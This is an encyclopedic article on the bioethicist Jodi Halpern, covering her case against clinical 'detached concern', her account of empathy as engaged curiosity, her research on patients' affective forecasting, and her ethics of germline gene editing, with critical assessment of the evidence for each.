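# Jodi Halpern: psychiatrist, philosopher and bioethicist at UC Berkeley

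## Training in medicine and philosophy, and a career at Berkeley

Jodi Halpern is an American psychiatrist and philosopher who holds a chair in bioethics at the University of California, Berkeley. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Her title has often also included the medical humanities, the study of illness and the care of the sick through literature, history, philosophy and the arts.

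Halpern made her name by arguing against "detached concern", an ideal in twentieth-century medicine that a doctor should understand and care for patients without responding emotionally to what they feel. She argued, most fully in her book *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001), that doctors who keep this distance understand their patients less well. Her argument now also bears on chatbots, which can write sympathetic replies to people who are ill, grieving or lonely. Whether those replies can serve the same purpose as a clinician's empathy depends partly on whether empathy requires feeling. Aspen Ideas' *Jodi Halpern*, a speaker profile from 2024, presents her as an authority on both empathy in health care and the ethics of AI, gene editing and neurotechnology, and lists her project on AI and therapeutic relationships, "Engineering Empathy". Thermal Speakers' *Jodi Halpern, MD, PhD*, a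 profile from the bureau that represents her, opens with her statement that "AI is changing our capacity for empathy and human relationships in fundamental ways."

Much of the public record of her career consists of short biographies like these two, which are less independent of one another than they look. The phrase "catalyzed a wave of change" describes her first book in both of them and in the Greenwall Foundation's *Jodi Lauren Halpern, MD, PhD*, and it describes her conception of clinical empathy in the Guggenheim Foundation's *Jodi Halpern*. The most likely explanation is that all four derive from a text that Halpern or her office supplied, so when they agree on a point, they may amount to a single source. They also give very few dates.

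### Yale and UCLA

Halpern earned a BA, an MD and a PhD in philosophy at Yale. According to Alibris' *Jodi Halpern*, a bookseller's copy of her author biography, she did her internship, the first year of supervised practice after medical school, at the UCLA/Wadsworth VA Medical Centers in Los Angeles, and then completed a residency in psychiatry at the UCLA Neuropsychiatric Institute. The World Economic Forum's *Jodi Halpern* profile lists a "Medicine and Psychiatry Residency", which probably counts the internship as part of the residency. After UCLA, according to Thermal Speakers, she became a Robert Wood Johnson Clinical Scholar, on a fellowship in health services, the study of how health care reaches patients and how well it works.

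Halpern's 1993 Yale dissertation, *Beyond "Detached Concern": The Cognitive and Ethical Function of Emotions in Medical Practice*, interpreted the ideal of detached concern as medicine's attempt to close a gap between managing diseases and recognizing patients as persons. She identified three beliefs that support the ideal. The first is that doctors' emotions interfere with objective diagnosis. The second is that a moral doctor is impartial and can care for every kind of patient out of duty, and that such a doctor is detached. The third is that doctors need empathy, but that empathy is purely cognitive, so a detached person can exercise it perfectly well. The third belief matters most for her later work, because it allows a medical school to teach both empathy and detachment without seeing a conflict.

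In an opening chapter, Halpern set out which features of emotions contribute to rational agency (the capacity to think and act for reasons) and which threaten it. She then turned to René Descartes, whose theory of the emotions came out of his scientific method. She argued that physicians inherited from him both the capacity to build powerful mechanistic models of disease and a failure to account for human experience, which such models do not capture. The third chapter deals with Immanuel Kant. People in medicine had looked to Kantian ethics, which demands equal respect for every person, to bring back regard for the patient. Halpern replied that Kant's impartiality does not require detachment, so a doctor can treat all patients as equals and still feel something in their presence. She added that doctors who are not emotionally engaged practice an impoverished form of Kantian ethics.

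If these chapters succeed, they remove reasons for detachment, but they do not yet give doctors a reason to be emotionally involved. In the fourth chapter, Halpern tried to supply one by analyzing clinical empathy, meaning a clinician's understanding of what an illness or situation means to a patient. To understand this, the doctor has to imagine what the patient is experiencing, and Halpern argued that emotions are essential for directing that imagination. This makes feeling part of how a doctor learns about a patient, which is a much stronger claim than that patients like warm doctors.

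In the dissertation's last chapter, Halpern granted that emotions can also obstruct judgment, so doctors need a way to regulate them without becoming detached. She proposed that doctors cultivate broad emotional attitudes such as curiosity and courage, which would move them toward a more realistic and respectful view of the patient. Curiosity stayed in her later work, and the Guggenheim Foundation sums up her mature conception of clinical empathy as "engaged curiosity". Judging by its abstract, the dissertation is entirely philosophical argument and includes no study of doctors or patients, so it did not test whether emotionally engaged doctors learn more from the people they treat.

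### Posts at Berkeley

Halpern probably joined the Berkeley faculty in the mid-1990s. She said on an undated interview page, Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*, that she had been a faculty member in bioethics there "for almost two decades". The estimate counts back from about 2012, the date of the latest dated item on the page. If it is right, she seems to have done a good part of her clinical training before completing her dissertation. An internship and a psychiatry residency together normally take four years in the United States, and the Clinical Scholar fellowship took further time. If she had begun all of this after 1993, she could hardly have reached Berkeley before the end of the decade.

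That same page lists her as an associate professor with an appointment in both the School of Public Health and the UC Berkeley–UCSF Joint Medical Program. Berkeley has no medical school of its own and trains doctors through the program with the University of California, San Francisco. UC Berkeley's 2022–23 catalog entry, *Health and Medical Sciences*, describes a five-year program. Students spend the first two and a half years at Berkeley, where they begin their medical studies while earning a master's degree in health and medical sciences from the School of Public Health. They then move to San Francisco, where they finish their clinical education and receive the MD.

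The program is small, with 16 students in a cohort, and teaches little of its science through lectures. According to the previous year's entry, UC Berkeley's *Health and Medical Sciences Program*, students take five semesters of problem-based learning, in which they study patient cases together and learn the biochemistry, pathology or pharmacology that each case requires. They also train in clinical skills and work with clinics in the East Bay for four semesters. The master's half ends in a thesis, in any field linked to human health. The program suits someone with Halpern's background, since every student does research for a master's degree while training for a medical degree.

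Both catalogs list Halpern's fields as public health, bioethics and patient autonomy, which is a patient's right to make decisions about his or her own care. They don't name course instructors, so they don't show which courses she taught. One course, Narrative and Medicine, gives an idea of how the medical humanities fit into a doctor's training. Students write about and discuss the feelings that their encounters with patients stir up. They also learn to treat a medical history as a text that different people can write and read from different and equally valid viewpoints. The course description in the 2021–22 catalog is written as if medical students will of course learn emotional detachment, and adds only that detachment "does not mean devoid of emotion". Halpern taught in this program, and she had attacked the ideal of detachment in her dissertation 28 years earlier. A single course description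 is weak evidence about medical education in general, but this one doesn't fit well with the wave of change that her biographies describe.

By that academic year Halpern was a full professor. She had also received a chair, which the World Economic Forum dates to 2019. The Forum and both foundations call it the "Chancellor's Chair", while an author profile, European Society of Medicine's *Jodi Halpern*, calls it the "University Chair, Class of 1940 Endowment". Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director*, which announced her appointment to help run Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, also uses "University Chair". None of these sources lists two chairs, so these are most likely different names for one endowed position.

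### Prizes and fellowships

Her first two honors were for student work at Yale. Medical students there have to write a research thesis, a tradition that *The Yale Medicine Thesis Digital Library* dates to 1839. They form their own hypothesis, find a faculty mentor and carry out the project. Halpern's thesis won the Louis Nahum Prize, according to Alibris.

Her philosophy dissertation won Yale's John Addison Porter Prize, which her biographies describe as an award for the outstanding Yale dissertation across all disciplines. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate school of arts and sciences* (2021) describes it more broadly, as a prize for a written work of scholarship in any field that gathers and relates facts or principles through original effort and makes the result "of general human interest". Halpern's dissertation, which related Descartes and Kant to patient care, suits that criterion. Any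 student enrolled for a degree can compete, with separate awards for undergraduates and for graduate and professional students. The prize doesn't necessarily identify the year's single best dissertation, since in 2021 three dissertations won the Porter Prize and a companion literary award, the Field Prize, between them.

Halpern's biographies seem to disagree about when she held a Rockefeller fellowship at Princeton. The World Economic Forum lists it between her residency and the Clinical Scholar award, which would make it part of her training if the list is chronological. Thermal Speakers puts it among the fellowships she received as a faculty member, which is probably right. Princeton has a program of Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Faculty Fellowships, which a Princeton publication on Issuu describes as a year in residence for scholars and teachers who want to write about ethics and human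 values. The name and subject both fit, and if this is the fellowship she held, she would already have had an academic post.

The Greenwall Foundation, which funds research in bioethics, lists Halpern in the "Class of 2008" of its Faculty Scholars Program, but the same page assigns her project to the 2004–2005 grant cycle. In May 2025, the foundation published *Foundation Announces Greenwall Faculty Scholars Class of 2028* (2025), so a class is evidently named for a year about three years after selection, presumably the year the award ends. By that rule, the Class of 2008 began in 2005, and both dates are correct.

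The Greenwall program, which supports early-career faculty, started in 2002 and chose her a few years later. Her project was "Affective Forecasting and Respecting Subjective Values in Healthcare Decision-Making". Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel in a future situation. People often do it badly, and patients choosing a treatment do it all the time. The award gave her time to immerse herself in that research and in behavioral economics, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Faculty Scholar Alum Jodi Halpern Brings Message of Empathic Curiosity* (2023). The project widened her subject from what doctors feel to include what patients expect to feel.

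Halpern's best-documented honor is a Guggenheim Fellowship. According to BroadwayWorld's *2022 Guggenheim Fellowships Announced; Complete List* (2022), the trustees of the John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation approved 180 fellows from almost 2,500 applicants on April 7, 2022, on the basis of "prior achievement and exceptional promise". The fellows came from 51 fields, and Halpern is the only one under Medicine & Health in the list reprinted in India Education Diary's *Announcing the 2022 Guggenheim Fellows* (2022). The fellowship supported *Remaking the Self in the Wake of Illness*, a book on how people change after serious illness.

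Thermal Speakers also lists undated fellowships from the Townsend Humanities Center and the University of California Women's Leadership Initiative, undated awards for mentorship and leadership, and undated endowed lectureships at Yale, Princeton, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere. Halpern was also the Marion Weber Healing Arts Fellow at Mesa Refuge, a writers' residency in California. According to Mesa Refuge's *Jodi Halpern*, she spent her time there on her illness book's last chapter, about social movements that grew out of shared grief.

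## Empathy as engaged curiosity: the argument that made Halpern's name

By the time Halpern published *From Detached Concern to Empathy* with Oxford University Press in 2001, doctors had been recommending emotional distance to one another for decades. Guidi and Traversa (2021), in *Empathy in patient care*, trace the ideal of detached concern to physicians writing in the 1950s and 1960s. Besides the concerns about objectivity and fairness that Halpern had taken up in her dissertation, many doctors believe that sharing in their patients' suffering day after day would burn them out.

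A detached doctor can still speak gently and look concerned. Halpern called this "detachment with a veneer of tenderness". Many of her opponents agreed that patients need to feel understood, so she had to show that detached doctors understand less.

### Emotion as a source of information

Halpern rejected two existing accounts of empathy. One treats it as detached insight, in which the doctor infers that a patient is afraid much as he or she infers an infection from a fever. But a doctor can correctly label a patient "anxious" and still have no idea what the anxiety is about. The other account, from psychoanalysis, treats empathy as merging, in which the doctor takes on the patient's feelings as if they were the doctor's own. Doctors who believe they already share a patient's feelings have little reason to ask about them. According to notes on a talk of hers published by the Center for Building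 a Culture of Empathy, "If the doctor says 'I know how you feel' you're in trouble".

Her own account, engaged curiosity, starts with what she called resonance, a spontaneous feeling similar to the other person's, such as growing anxious around an anxious person. The feeling prompts the doctor to imagine the patient's situation in detail, and curiosity leads the doctor to check whether they have imagined it correctly. Suppose a patient awaiting an operation says that she is fine, but her doctor feels a growing sense of dread while listening. On Halpern's account, the doctor should treat the dread as a clue and ask the patient what she expects to happen after the operation, whereas a detached doctor would put the dread aside and one who merged with the patient would assume that she felt it too.

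The argument behind this has roughly four steps:

1. Emotions direct attention and carry information, so they are part of how people come to understand one another.
2. Doctors who suppress their emotional responses therefore miss facts about their patients.
3. Emotional responses can mislead, especially when doctors project their own feelings onto patients, but self-awareness and curiosity can correct the mistakes.
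4. Emotionally engaged doctors therefore make better diagnoses, treat patients more effectively and do more to support their autonomy.

Halpern defended the first and third steps together in a chapter on "emotional reasoning". She discussed features of emotion that philosophers and doctors have often criticized. Emotions link ideas by association instead of logic, produce gut feelings that people can't immediately justify, and have inertia, meaning they can persist after the facts have changed. She argued that doctors who recognize these features in themselves can make use of them. For example, an association that makes no logical sense may lead a doctor to ask a question that a checklist would have left out.

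The second step is the most open to objection, because many emotional clues are visible to anyone who pays attention. A doctor can notice a patient looking away, guess that he is embarrassed and ask a tactful question without feeling any embarrassment. Halpern's best answer is that patients hold things back. She wrote in 2012 that repeated studies show patients give only superficial clues about their histories until they sense empathy, and only then disclose what makes them anxious. If that is right, the doctor's manner affects which facts there are to notice, but it is still unclear whether the doctor has to feel something or only seem interested. Much of the communication research she relied on measured whether doctors noticed and acknowledged emotion, which a skilled but detached doctor could do well.

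### Ms. G. and the right to refuse treatment

Halpern's main case in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* is a patient she called Ms. G., who refused life-saving treatment. Her doctors regarded her as competent to decide and left her to her choice. Candilis, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book in 2002, wrote that many people would call this outcome "pseudoempathy" or, more harshly, abandonment. In a 2014 lecture with the same title as the book, Halpern described what is probably the same case as abandonment "under the guise of respecting autonomy".

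A competent adult may refuse any treatment, even one that would save their life. On a common view of autonomy, doctors need only explain the options, check that the patient understands them, and then leave the decision to the patient. Halpern called this non-interference and thought it incomplete. Drawing on Kant, she argued that autonomy also involves deliberative freedom, the ability to weigh one's own ends and choose among them. Patients can lose some of this freedom while remaining lucid. Someone in despair may understand every fact about her treatment but be unable to imagine a life worth having afterward. This difficulty became central to Halpern's later work on how patients picture their futures.

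In Ms. G.'s case, detached doctors would hear a clear and consistent refusal and see no reason to keep talking. Emotionally engaged doctors would feel some of her hopelessness and become curious about it. They would ask what exactly had become unbearable, and the conversation might restore some of her ability to think. Halpern considered this part of respecting her autonomy, because people recover the ability to deliberate partly through other people.

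The case is persuasive that Ms. G.'s doctors owed her more time and interest. It can't show that she would have changed her mind, or how many refusals come from despair rather than settled values. There is also a risk that a doctor who is convinced a refusal is "really" despair will stop taking it seriously. Halpern's argument supports staying with the patient, but justifying treatment against her will would take a further argument.

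### The 2003 and 2014 papers

In "What is clinical empathy?" (2003), Halpern argued that leading medical educators had redefined empathy as a form of detached cognition in order to make it a reliable professional skill. Outside medicine, empathy involves emotional resonance. The Society of General Internal Medicine, whose journal published the paper, had for instance defined it as correctly recognizing what someone else feels without feeling it too. Halpern shared the educators' goal of understanding patients' emotions, but argued that emotional attunement serves that goal better than detachment does.

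Oxford reissued *From Detached Concern to Empathy* in 2011 with an additional preface and the text otherwise unchanged. Halpern revised her account in a 2014 paper, "From idealized clinical empathy to empathic communication in medical care", which described clinical empathy as a "genuine, emotionally engaged interest" in learning more about the patient's complex point of view. Curiosity was already part of her 2001 account, but so was a demanding exercise of imagination, in which doctors used their own feelings to assemble a picture of the patient's experience. The 2014 description is less demanding, because doctors who are interested in a patient's point of view don't need to have reproduced it and can learn a good deal about it by asking.

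### Reviews, and the phrase "seminal work"

Reviewers mostly admired *From Detached Concern to Empathy*. Patricia Benner called it "remarkable" in a 2003 review and thought it had implications for all the helping professions. The *Journal of Clinical Ethics* ran a full commentary on it, *Empathy as epistemological tool* (2003). In the *BMJ*, Philip Berry described Halpern's model as the result of "common sense imaginatively applied", but thought her "a little harsh" in believing that detached concern was the norm. Candilis praised the writing and the case histories, found the middle chapters somewhat dense, and pointed out that the main idea "is not new to psychiatry or ethics".

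Thermal Speakers' biography of Halpern says that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called *From Detached Concern to Empathy* a "seminal work", without naming a reviewer or a date. The likely source is a two-page review by S. K. Hull from February 2002, which is included in a list of the book's reviews. If so, the phrase is one reviewer's opinion, not the journal's. More importantly, Hull was writing within about a year of publication, too early to know what the book would lead to, so "seminal" would have been a prediction.

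### Did medical education change?

Stefanello (2021), in *Your pain is not mine*, writes that it is hard to find a medical school program without empathy among its educational goals, and that over about 20 years clinical empathy "slowly but steadily replaced detached concern" as medicine's core value. Betzler (2018), in *How to clarify the aims of empathy in medicine*, thinks this enthusiasm has made empathy an "ideal" that needs scrutiny before schools expand their training programs. Scholars in several countries cite Halpern when describing this change, including Saito, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), who work mainly in Japan, in *The Impact of Empathy and Coping Traits on Psychological Responses*.

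The timing makes it hard to credit her book with medicine's shift toward empathy. The Association of American Medical Colleges had included empathy in its learning objectives for medical students by 1999, two years before the book came out. Halpern herself wrote in 2012 that physicians had been skeptical about empathy "until the past two decades", which puts the start of the shift in the early 1990s. She attributed the change to research findings. She probably gave an existing movement its best philosophical argument, which is a considerable achievement.

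It is also unclear which kind of empathy the schools adopted. According to *Comparison of empathy profiles of medical students*, research on medical education still widely treats empathy as mostly cognitive, the view Halpern attacked in 2003. Guidi and Traversa, who published in the same year as Stefanello, concluded almost the opposite, that medical training still promotes detached concern. The two accounts are compatible if Stefanello describes what schools officially aim for and Guidi and Traversa describe what students learn on the wards.

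In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, Halawi and Khalaf (2026) surveyed 251 medical students in Sweden between March and August 2023, using a questionnaire that Halawi and colleagues had based on Halpern's idea of engaged curiosity. Students rated 16 statements about whether patients' emotions matter to diagnosis and treatment and whether empathy has clinical value. The average score was 53.4 on a scale from 16 to 64. Among students in their first three years, 39.1% scored high (56 or more), compared with 25.5% of those in years four to six, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.030).

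Fifty students also left written comments, many of which defended detachment. One student described switching empathy off as "a type of coping strategy that you learn as a doctor". A fifth-year student wrote that "you don't have time to empathize with a patient's pain or losses" if you want to reach a diagnosis quickly. Others thought empathy was useful in diagnosing psychological illness but irrelevant to a broken leg.

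The study can't establish that Swedish medical training wears empathy away, because Halawi and Khalaf questioned different students at a single point in time and so didn't observe anyone's score fall. They recruited through Facebook groups, where students with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The students commented when asked which statements were unclear or irrelevant, which invites objections. The student who called detachment a coping strategy was in his third year, so he belonged to the group with the higher scores. The study does show that, 22 years after Halpern's book, some medical students were still unembarrassed to give the traditional reasons for detachment.

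### Can a doctor know what a patient feels?

Stefanello accepts that empathy has benefits but thinks Halpern's version exposes doctors to burnout, makes them partial and encourages them to overestimate what they know.

The evidence on burnout supports Halpern more than the Swedish students would expect. Saito and colleagues followed 30 medical and 88 nursing students in Japan for two years, from clinical training into their first jobs. Students who reported more personal distress, meaning anxiety in the face of other people's suffering, also reported more burnout. Those with more sympathy and concern for others reported less. The researchers sorted the students into three groups, and the group that combined high empathy with active ways of coping had the lowest average burnout at the end, at 25.7 points. The group low in both empathy and coping averaged 30.0, and the highly distressed group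 33.7. Fewer than a third of the 390 students invited took part in both surveys, and good coping may explain much of the difference. Still, low empathy doesn't seem to protect much against burnout. The results are less favorable to resonance, because catching a patient's anxiety is closer to personal distress than to concern.

The charge of partiality is harder to answer. Stefanello cites brain-imaging research in which both Chinese and white participants responded less strongly to the pain of people of another race. Doctors who rely on resonance may therefore learn most from patients who resemble them. The psychologist Paul Bloom had made a similar case against empathy in public policy. Halpern accepted several of his points in a *Huffington Post* essay, but replied that the deeper problem lies in our reasoning, because we struggle to bring empathy, justice and efficiency into one coherent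 view. That is a fair answer about policy, but it doesn't help doctors who are less curious about some patients than others and may not notice.

Stefanello's most serious objection is that doctors can't get inside a patient's experience and shouldn't try. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Goldie between imagining what I would do in your circumstances and imagining being you. Goldie argued that the second fails whenever a decision depends on the character of the person making it, because only that person can take a first-person stance toward his or her own thoughts. Someone who tries it risks usurping the other person's agency. Ms. G.'s refusal was surely a decision of this kind. Stefanello also cites evidence that, across nine experiments, telling people to take their partner's perspective didn't make them any better at predicting the partner's preferences and opinions,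 and may have made them worse.

Halpern has a good reply, at least for the 2014 version of her argument. Engaged curiosity starts from the assumption that the doctor doesn't know, and in her talk she described each person as "a mystery". The experiments tested people who were told to imagine a partner's views, whereas a curious doctor asks the patient. The reply works less well for the 2001 book, where she urged physicians to imagine "how it feels to have a certain illness, disability, or psychological injury". The literary scholar Rebecca Garden, whom Stefanello quotes, objected that this makes the patient's experience part of the doctor's expertise, when the patient is the expert on it.

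Even the later version depends on patients being able to correct their doctors. Stefanello points out that doctors often regard sick people as confused or too emotional to be reliable, and that patients from marginalized groups are believed even less. A doctor can be sincerely curious about such a patient and still not believe the patient's answers.

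## From patients' imagined futures to the ethics of new technologies

Patients usually know how they feel now, but many treatment decisions depend on how they will feel in a year or in ten years, and they can easily be wrong about that. Halpern took up this problem in her Greenwall project on affective forecasting, and she later discussed the same kind of error in her arguments about gene editing.

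### Predicting life with an illness

In hemodialysis, a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in several long sessions a week. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (2005) compared the moods of dialysis patients and healthy people by ecological momentary assessment, which means asking people how they feel at many moments of ordinary life instead of having them sum it up later. It found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people tend to assume that life on dialysis would be miserable, and those in the study who tried to forecast it did not foresee that patients would adapt so well. They also remembered their own moods as worse than they had been, while patients remembered theirs quite accurately, so the healthy group's low forecasts may partly reflect a tendency to underestimate moods in general.

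Patients still think illness lowers their quality of life, but by less than healthy people imagine. In research that *Decision-making strategies* describes, people rated quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, rated theirs at 0.92, while healthy people guessed 0.80. Some patients may overstate how well they are doing. According to *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, patients do misreport their well-being, but healthy people also mispredict it.

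In a 2008 paper, Halpern and Robert Arnold, a palliative care physician, presented this research to doctors. They described three ways forecasts go wrong. People focus on what an illness will change and forget how much will stay the same, they underestimate their ability to cope, and they don't foresee that their values may change. A keen runner who is about to lose a leg may picture the races she will miss and forget the friends and job she will keep. She can hardly imagine that in three years she may not care much about running. Halpern and Arnold drew most of this from psychology outside medicine, and acknowledged that no research had directly tested how accurately patients predict their own well-being when they make medical decisions.

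Patients can also be too hopeful. *Accuracy of Expected Symptoms and Subsequent Quality of Life Measures* followed people with the chronic lung disease COPD for two years. Most had been too optimistic about their future health, and those who misjudged their coming breathlessness and distress reported a lower quality of life. *Divergent directions of bias* (2026) gives the example of patients choosing between types of dialysis, who often underestimate how burdensome years of treatment will be. One way to reconcile these findings is that people underestimate how likely they are to get worse but overestimate how unhappy a given loss would make them. Whatever the explanation, a doctor who assures every patient that they will adapt will mislead some of them.

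### Who should correct a mistaken forecast?

Suppose a patient refuses an amputation because she is sure that life with one leg would be unbearable. If she is probably wrong, should her refusal still stand?

Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain argued in 2008 that forecasting errors can distort judgment badly enough to disable a patient's capacity to decide. They thought this could justify "some degree of paternalism", meaning interfering with a patient's choice for the patient's own good. But *Affective forecasting may impact medical ethics* reports that Rhodes and Strain also thought doctors, families and policymakers make the same errors, which makes it less obvious who should correct them.

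In *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, Gligorov (2009) replied that patients with forecasting biases still have decision-making capacity. They can understand the diagnosis and the options, apply them to their own case and give reasons that fit their values. They are mistaken about what a good life requires, but nearly everyone makes that mistake. Gligorov added that paternalism couldn't restore these patients' autonomy because they have no unbiased state to return to, whereas a depressed patient who refuses treatment may choose differently once the depression lifts. Even people who have recovered from a disaster keep making the error, because they misremember how they felt.

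This is a strong reply to Rhodes and Strain, but Gligorov overstated it in calling the bias "incorrigible". *Decision-making strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to think about how they might adapt to a disability, and the gap between healthy people's estimates and patients' own ratings shrank. If a conversation can narrow that gap, doctors don't have to choose between staying silent and coercing patients.

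Gligorov also suggested that doctors mostly escape the bias because they predict other people's feelings from experience with past patients. Some probably do, but healthy people misjudge others when they underestimate how well sick people feel, and doctors' own hopes can also affect their predictions. Halpern gave an example in a HuffPost blog essay, *'Empathic Civilization'*. The surgeon Christiaan Barnard, crushed by the death of his first heart transplant patient, urged Philip Blaiberg to join him in a glorious mission. Blaiberg recovered at first, then suffered painful complications and died, while Barnard became famous.

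Halpern's own position lies between these two. In *When Concretized Emotion-Belief Complexes Derail Decision-Making Capacity* (2012), she argued that after a trauma some people form emotionally grounded beliefs that no evidence can shift. Such a patient can pass the standard legal and medical tests of capacity and still be unable to appreciate what her future life would be like. Halpern wanted to work out when caregivers are obliged to intervene. This goes beyond her earlier discussion of Ms. G., the patient who refused life-saving treatment. Her argument there supported only staying and talking.

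When Halpern discussed consent on *The Limits of Medical Consent*, an episode of the radio program Philosophy Talk, a host asked why doctors should treat a traumatized patient's decision differently from that of someone who just decides badly. The 2012 paper suggests the reason is that the bad decision-maker could still change his mind if shown good evidence. This distinction is clear in theory but would be hard to apply at the bedside, because a patient who can't take in the evidence about adaptation may sound exactly like one who has taken it in and isn't persuaded. The runner might accept that she would be content in three years and still not want to become a person who doesn't care about running, and the forecasting research doesn't show that she would be wrong.

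### Neighbors after a war

Halpern had meanwhile applied her account of empathy to survivors of ethnic war, who had much better reasons for fear. In *Rehumanizing the Other* (2004), she and Harvey Weinstein, associate director of Berkeley's Human Rights Center, argued that rebuilding roads and courts does not make survivors feel safe with the neighbors who turned on them. Stereotypes outlast the fighting, and people who can't see former enemies as individuals can't reconcile with them. They considered empathy a critical part of the remedy.

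They developed the idea in *Empathy and rehumanization after mass violence* (2004), a chapter in a book on Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. It opens with two interviews from 2000. A Croat man in Vukovar said that neighbors had done the killing. A Bosniak woman in Mostar said that everyone was only pretending to be nice and that the hatred would last forever. She was predicting her own future feelings, as patients do, but with far more evidence.

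In the HuffPost essay, Halpern argued that sympathy was not enough. Two South African widows visited Eugene de Kock, the police colonel who had murdered their husbands, and forgave him when they saw him chained and despairing. Halpern admired this but noticed that they expressed no curiosity about who he was. She found a better model in Dobrinka, a Serb, and Marija, a Croat, who had worked together for a decade to find and commemorate the sons lost by mothers on both sides. They often disagreed and sometimes disliked each other, but each wanted to know what the other thought.

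The story illustrates well what Halpern means by empathy between former enemies. It is weak evidence that empathy leads to reconciliation, because these women had chosen to cooperate, and ten years of shared work may have caused their curiosity rather than resulted from it.

### *Remaking the Self in the Wake of Illness*

Halpern received her Guggenheim Fellowship for a book about people who lose their health in the prime of life, and whose core values and identity shift as a result. These people have already undergone the kind of change that patients fail to foresee when they make the third forecasting error.

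Psychologists often call such changes post-traumatic growth. According to Scientific American's *Post-Traumatic Growth*, Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun coined the term for the positive changes that many people report after an illness, a bereavement or an assault. In a personal essay on KevinMD, *Surviving and thriving after life's most difficult moments* (2023), one woman doubted that the term fitted her own recovery, because its definition requires a reshaping of beliefs that she hadn't experienced. She also cited researchers who think that reported growth often reflects abilities people had before the trauma. To settle that question, psychologists would need to know what people were like beforehand, and they rarely do.

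According to the Guggenheim Foundation, Halpern's book "critically rethinks" post-traumatic growth and examines how people find emotional security when the future is radically uncertain. The last chapter, which she worked on at Mesa Refuge, goes well beyond the psychology of individual patients and connects illness and disability activism with the reproductive rights and Black Lives Matter movements.

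The book had probably not been published as of December 2026, when there was no sign of a publisher's listing. The Greenwall Foundation lists it as a 2023 book, but Aspen Ideas still called it "upcoming" in 2024.

### Genome editing and inherited advantage

The clearest link between Halpern's work on forecasting and her ethics of technology is a case in *Societal and Ethical Impacts of Germline Genome Editing*, a paper she wrote with four colleagues (Halpern, O'Hara and colleagues, 2019). In 1989 Oregon set out to extend Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To free up money, the state ranked treatments by effectiveness, using the public's ratings of quality of life with different conditions. The paper points out that able-bodied people rate life with a disability much more negatively than disabled people do, so the plan brought a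 common forecasting error into public policy. The federal government refused to approve it on the ground that it discriminated against people with disabilities.

Halpern and her colleagues feared that the public would make the same mistake when deciding which conditions to remove from future generations. Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In late 2018 a scientist in China announced the births of babies whose CCR5 gene he had edited to protect them from HIV. Many scientists condemned the experiment, and some called for a moratorium.

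By then Halpern was working with people who develop such tools. She co-founded and leads the Berkeley Group for the Ethics and Regulation of Innovative Technologies, and the Guggenheim Foundation describes her as doing "embedded research" with scientists in gene editing and AI. She therefore knows the technology better than most ethicists do, but she also has ties to the people whose work she judges. Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, which develops gene editing, helped fund both of her main papers on the subject, though both argue for stricter conditions on its use.

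Doxzen and Halpern (2020), in *Focusing on Human Rights*, rejected the usual idea that gene editing is acceptable as treatment and unacceptable as enhancement, because the boundary between the two moves. Doctors now give cholesterol drugs to people whose levels they would once have considered normal, and an edit that permanently lowered the risk of heart disease might also come to be seen as treatment. Doxzen and Halpern thought regulators should worry instead about the exclusion of disabled people and the effect of wealth.

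Doxzen and Halpern argued that because germline editing requires in vitro fertilization, which is expensive, mainly the wealthy would use it for the foreseeable future. Their children would then inherit a health advantage on top of money and schooling. Doxzen and Halpern drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a capitalist society can tolerate different groups leading in wealth, education or health, but that it is unjust for the same group to dominate in every area. They added that supporters of free markets have a reason to agree, since capitalism arose as an alternative to dynastic control of wealth. A short biography in Worth summarizes the conclusion as a "new kind of intergenerational injustice", in which wealth determines some families' genetic health.

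Doxzen and Halpern acknowledged that IVF accounted for only 1.5% of US births in 2012, so editing is unlikely to change the species soon. Heredity would also dilute the advantage, because parents pass on only one of their two copies of each gene. An edit could disappear from a family within a few generations unless its members used editing again or had children with other carriers. Wealthy families could do both, but they would have to keep paying for the editing.

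The price could also fall, as it often does with new technology, which would ease the worry about wealth but worsen the worry about disability. Many deaf people value their language and community and don't see deafness as something to cure. If editing became cheap and normal, parents would face pressure to use it, and the remaining deaf children might be more isolated than deaf children are now.

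As a safeguard, Halpern and her coauthors proposed a Human Rights Impact Assessment, a set of seven questions that Lawrence Gostin and Jonathan Mann devised for public health in 1994. The questions include whether a measure reaches the right people, whether a less intrusive one would work, and how heavily it burdens human rights. In the 2019 paper, they applied some of these questions to the CCR5 babies. Safer ways of preventing HIV exist, the edit may leave children more vulnerable to influenza, and the consent forms described the procedure as "AIDS vaccine development". For Tay-Sachs, an incurable inherited disease, assessors would consider whether wider access to genetic screening could meet the same need.

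The assessment may not do what Doxzen and Halpern wanted. They called for an approach based on rights, in which rights limit what society may do even for a large gain in health. Yet they also described the assessment as a way to find out whether the benefits of an edit outweigh its "disproportionate rights burdens". If benefits can outweigh those burdens, rights do little to limit what society may do. The 2019 paper also left open how anyone would enforce the result.

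Other defenders of human rights would reject a case-by-case approach. OpenGlobalRights' *Reproductive gene editing imperils universal human rights* argues that once society permits any heritable editing, nobody will be able to contain it. This prediction may be wrong, but Halpern's approach also depends on a prediction, that regulators will be able to refuse the next application after approving the first.

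### The Kavli Center

In December 2021 the Kavli Foundation, which mainly funds basic science, announced two Centers for Ethics, Science, and the Public, one at Berkeley and one at Cambridge. Part of the impetus came from a Yale experiment in which the neuroscientist Nenad Sestan restored circulation and some cell function in a dead pig's brain. In the Kavli Foundation's *Behind Our Work*, its science and society director, Brooke Smith, recalled wondering how prepared other scientists would be for the questions such work raises.

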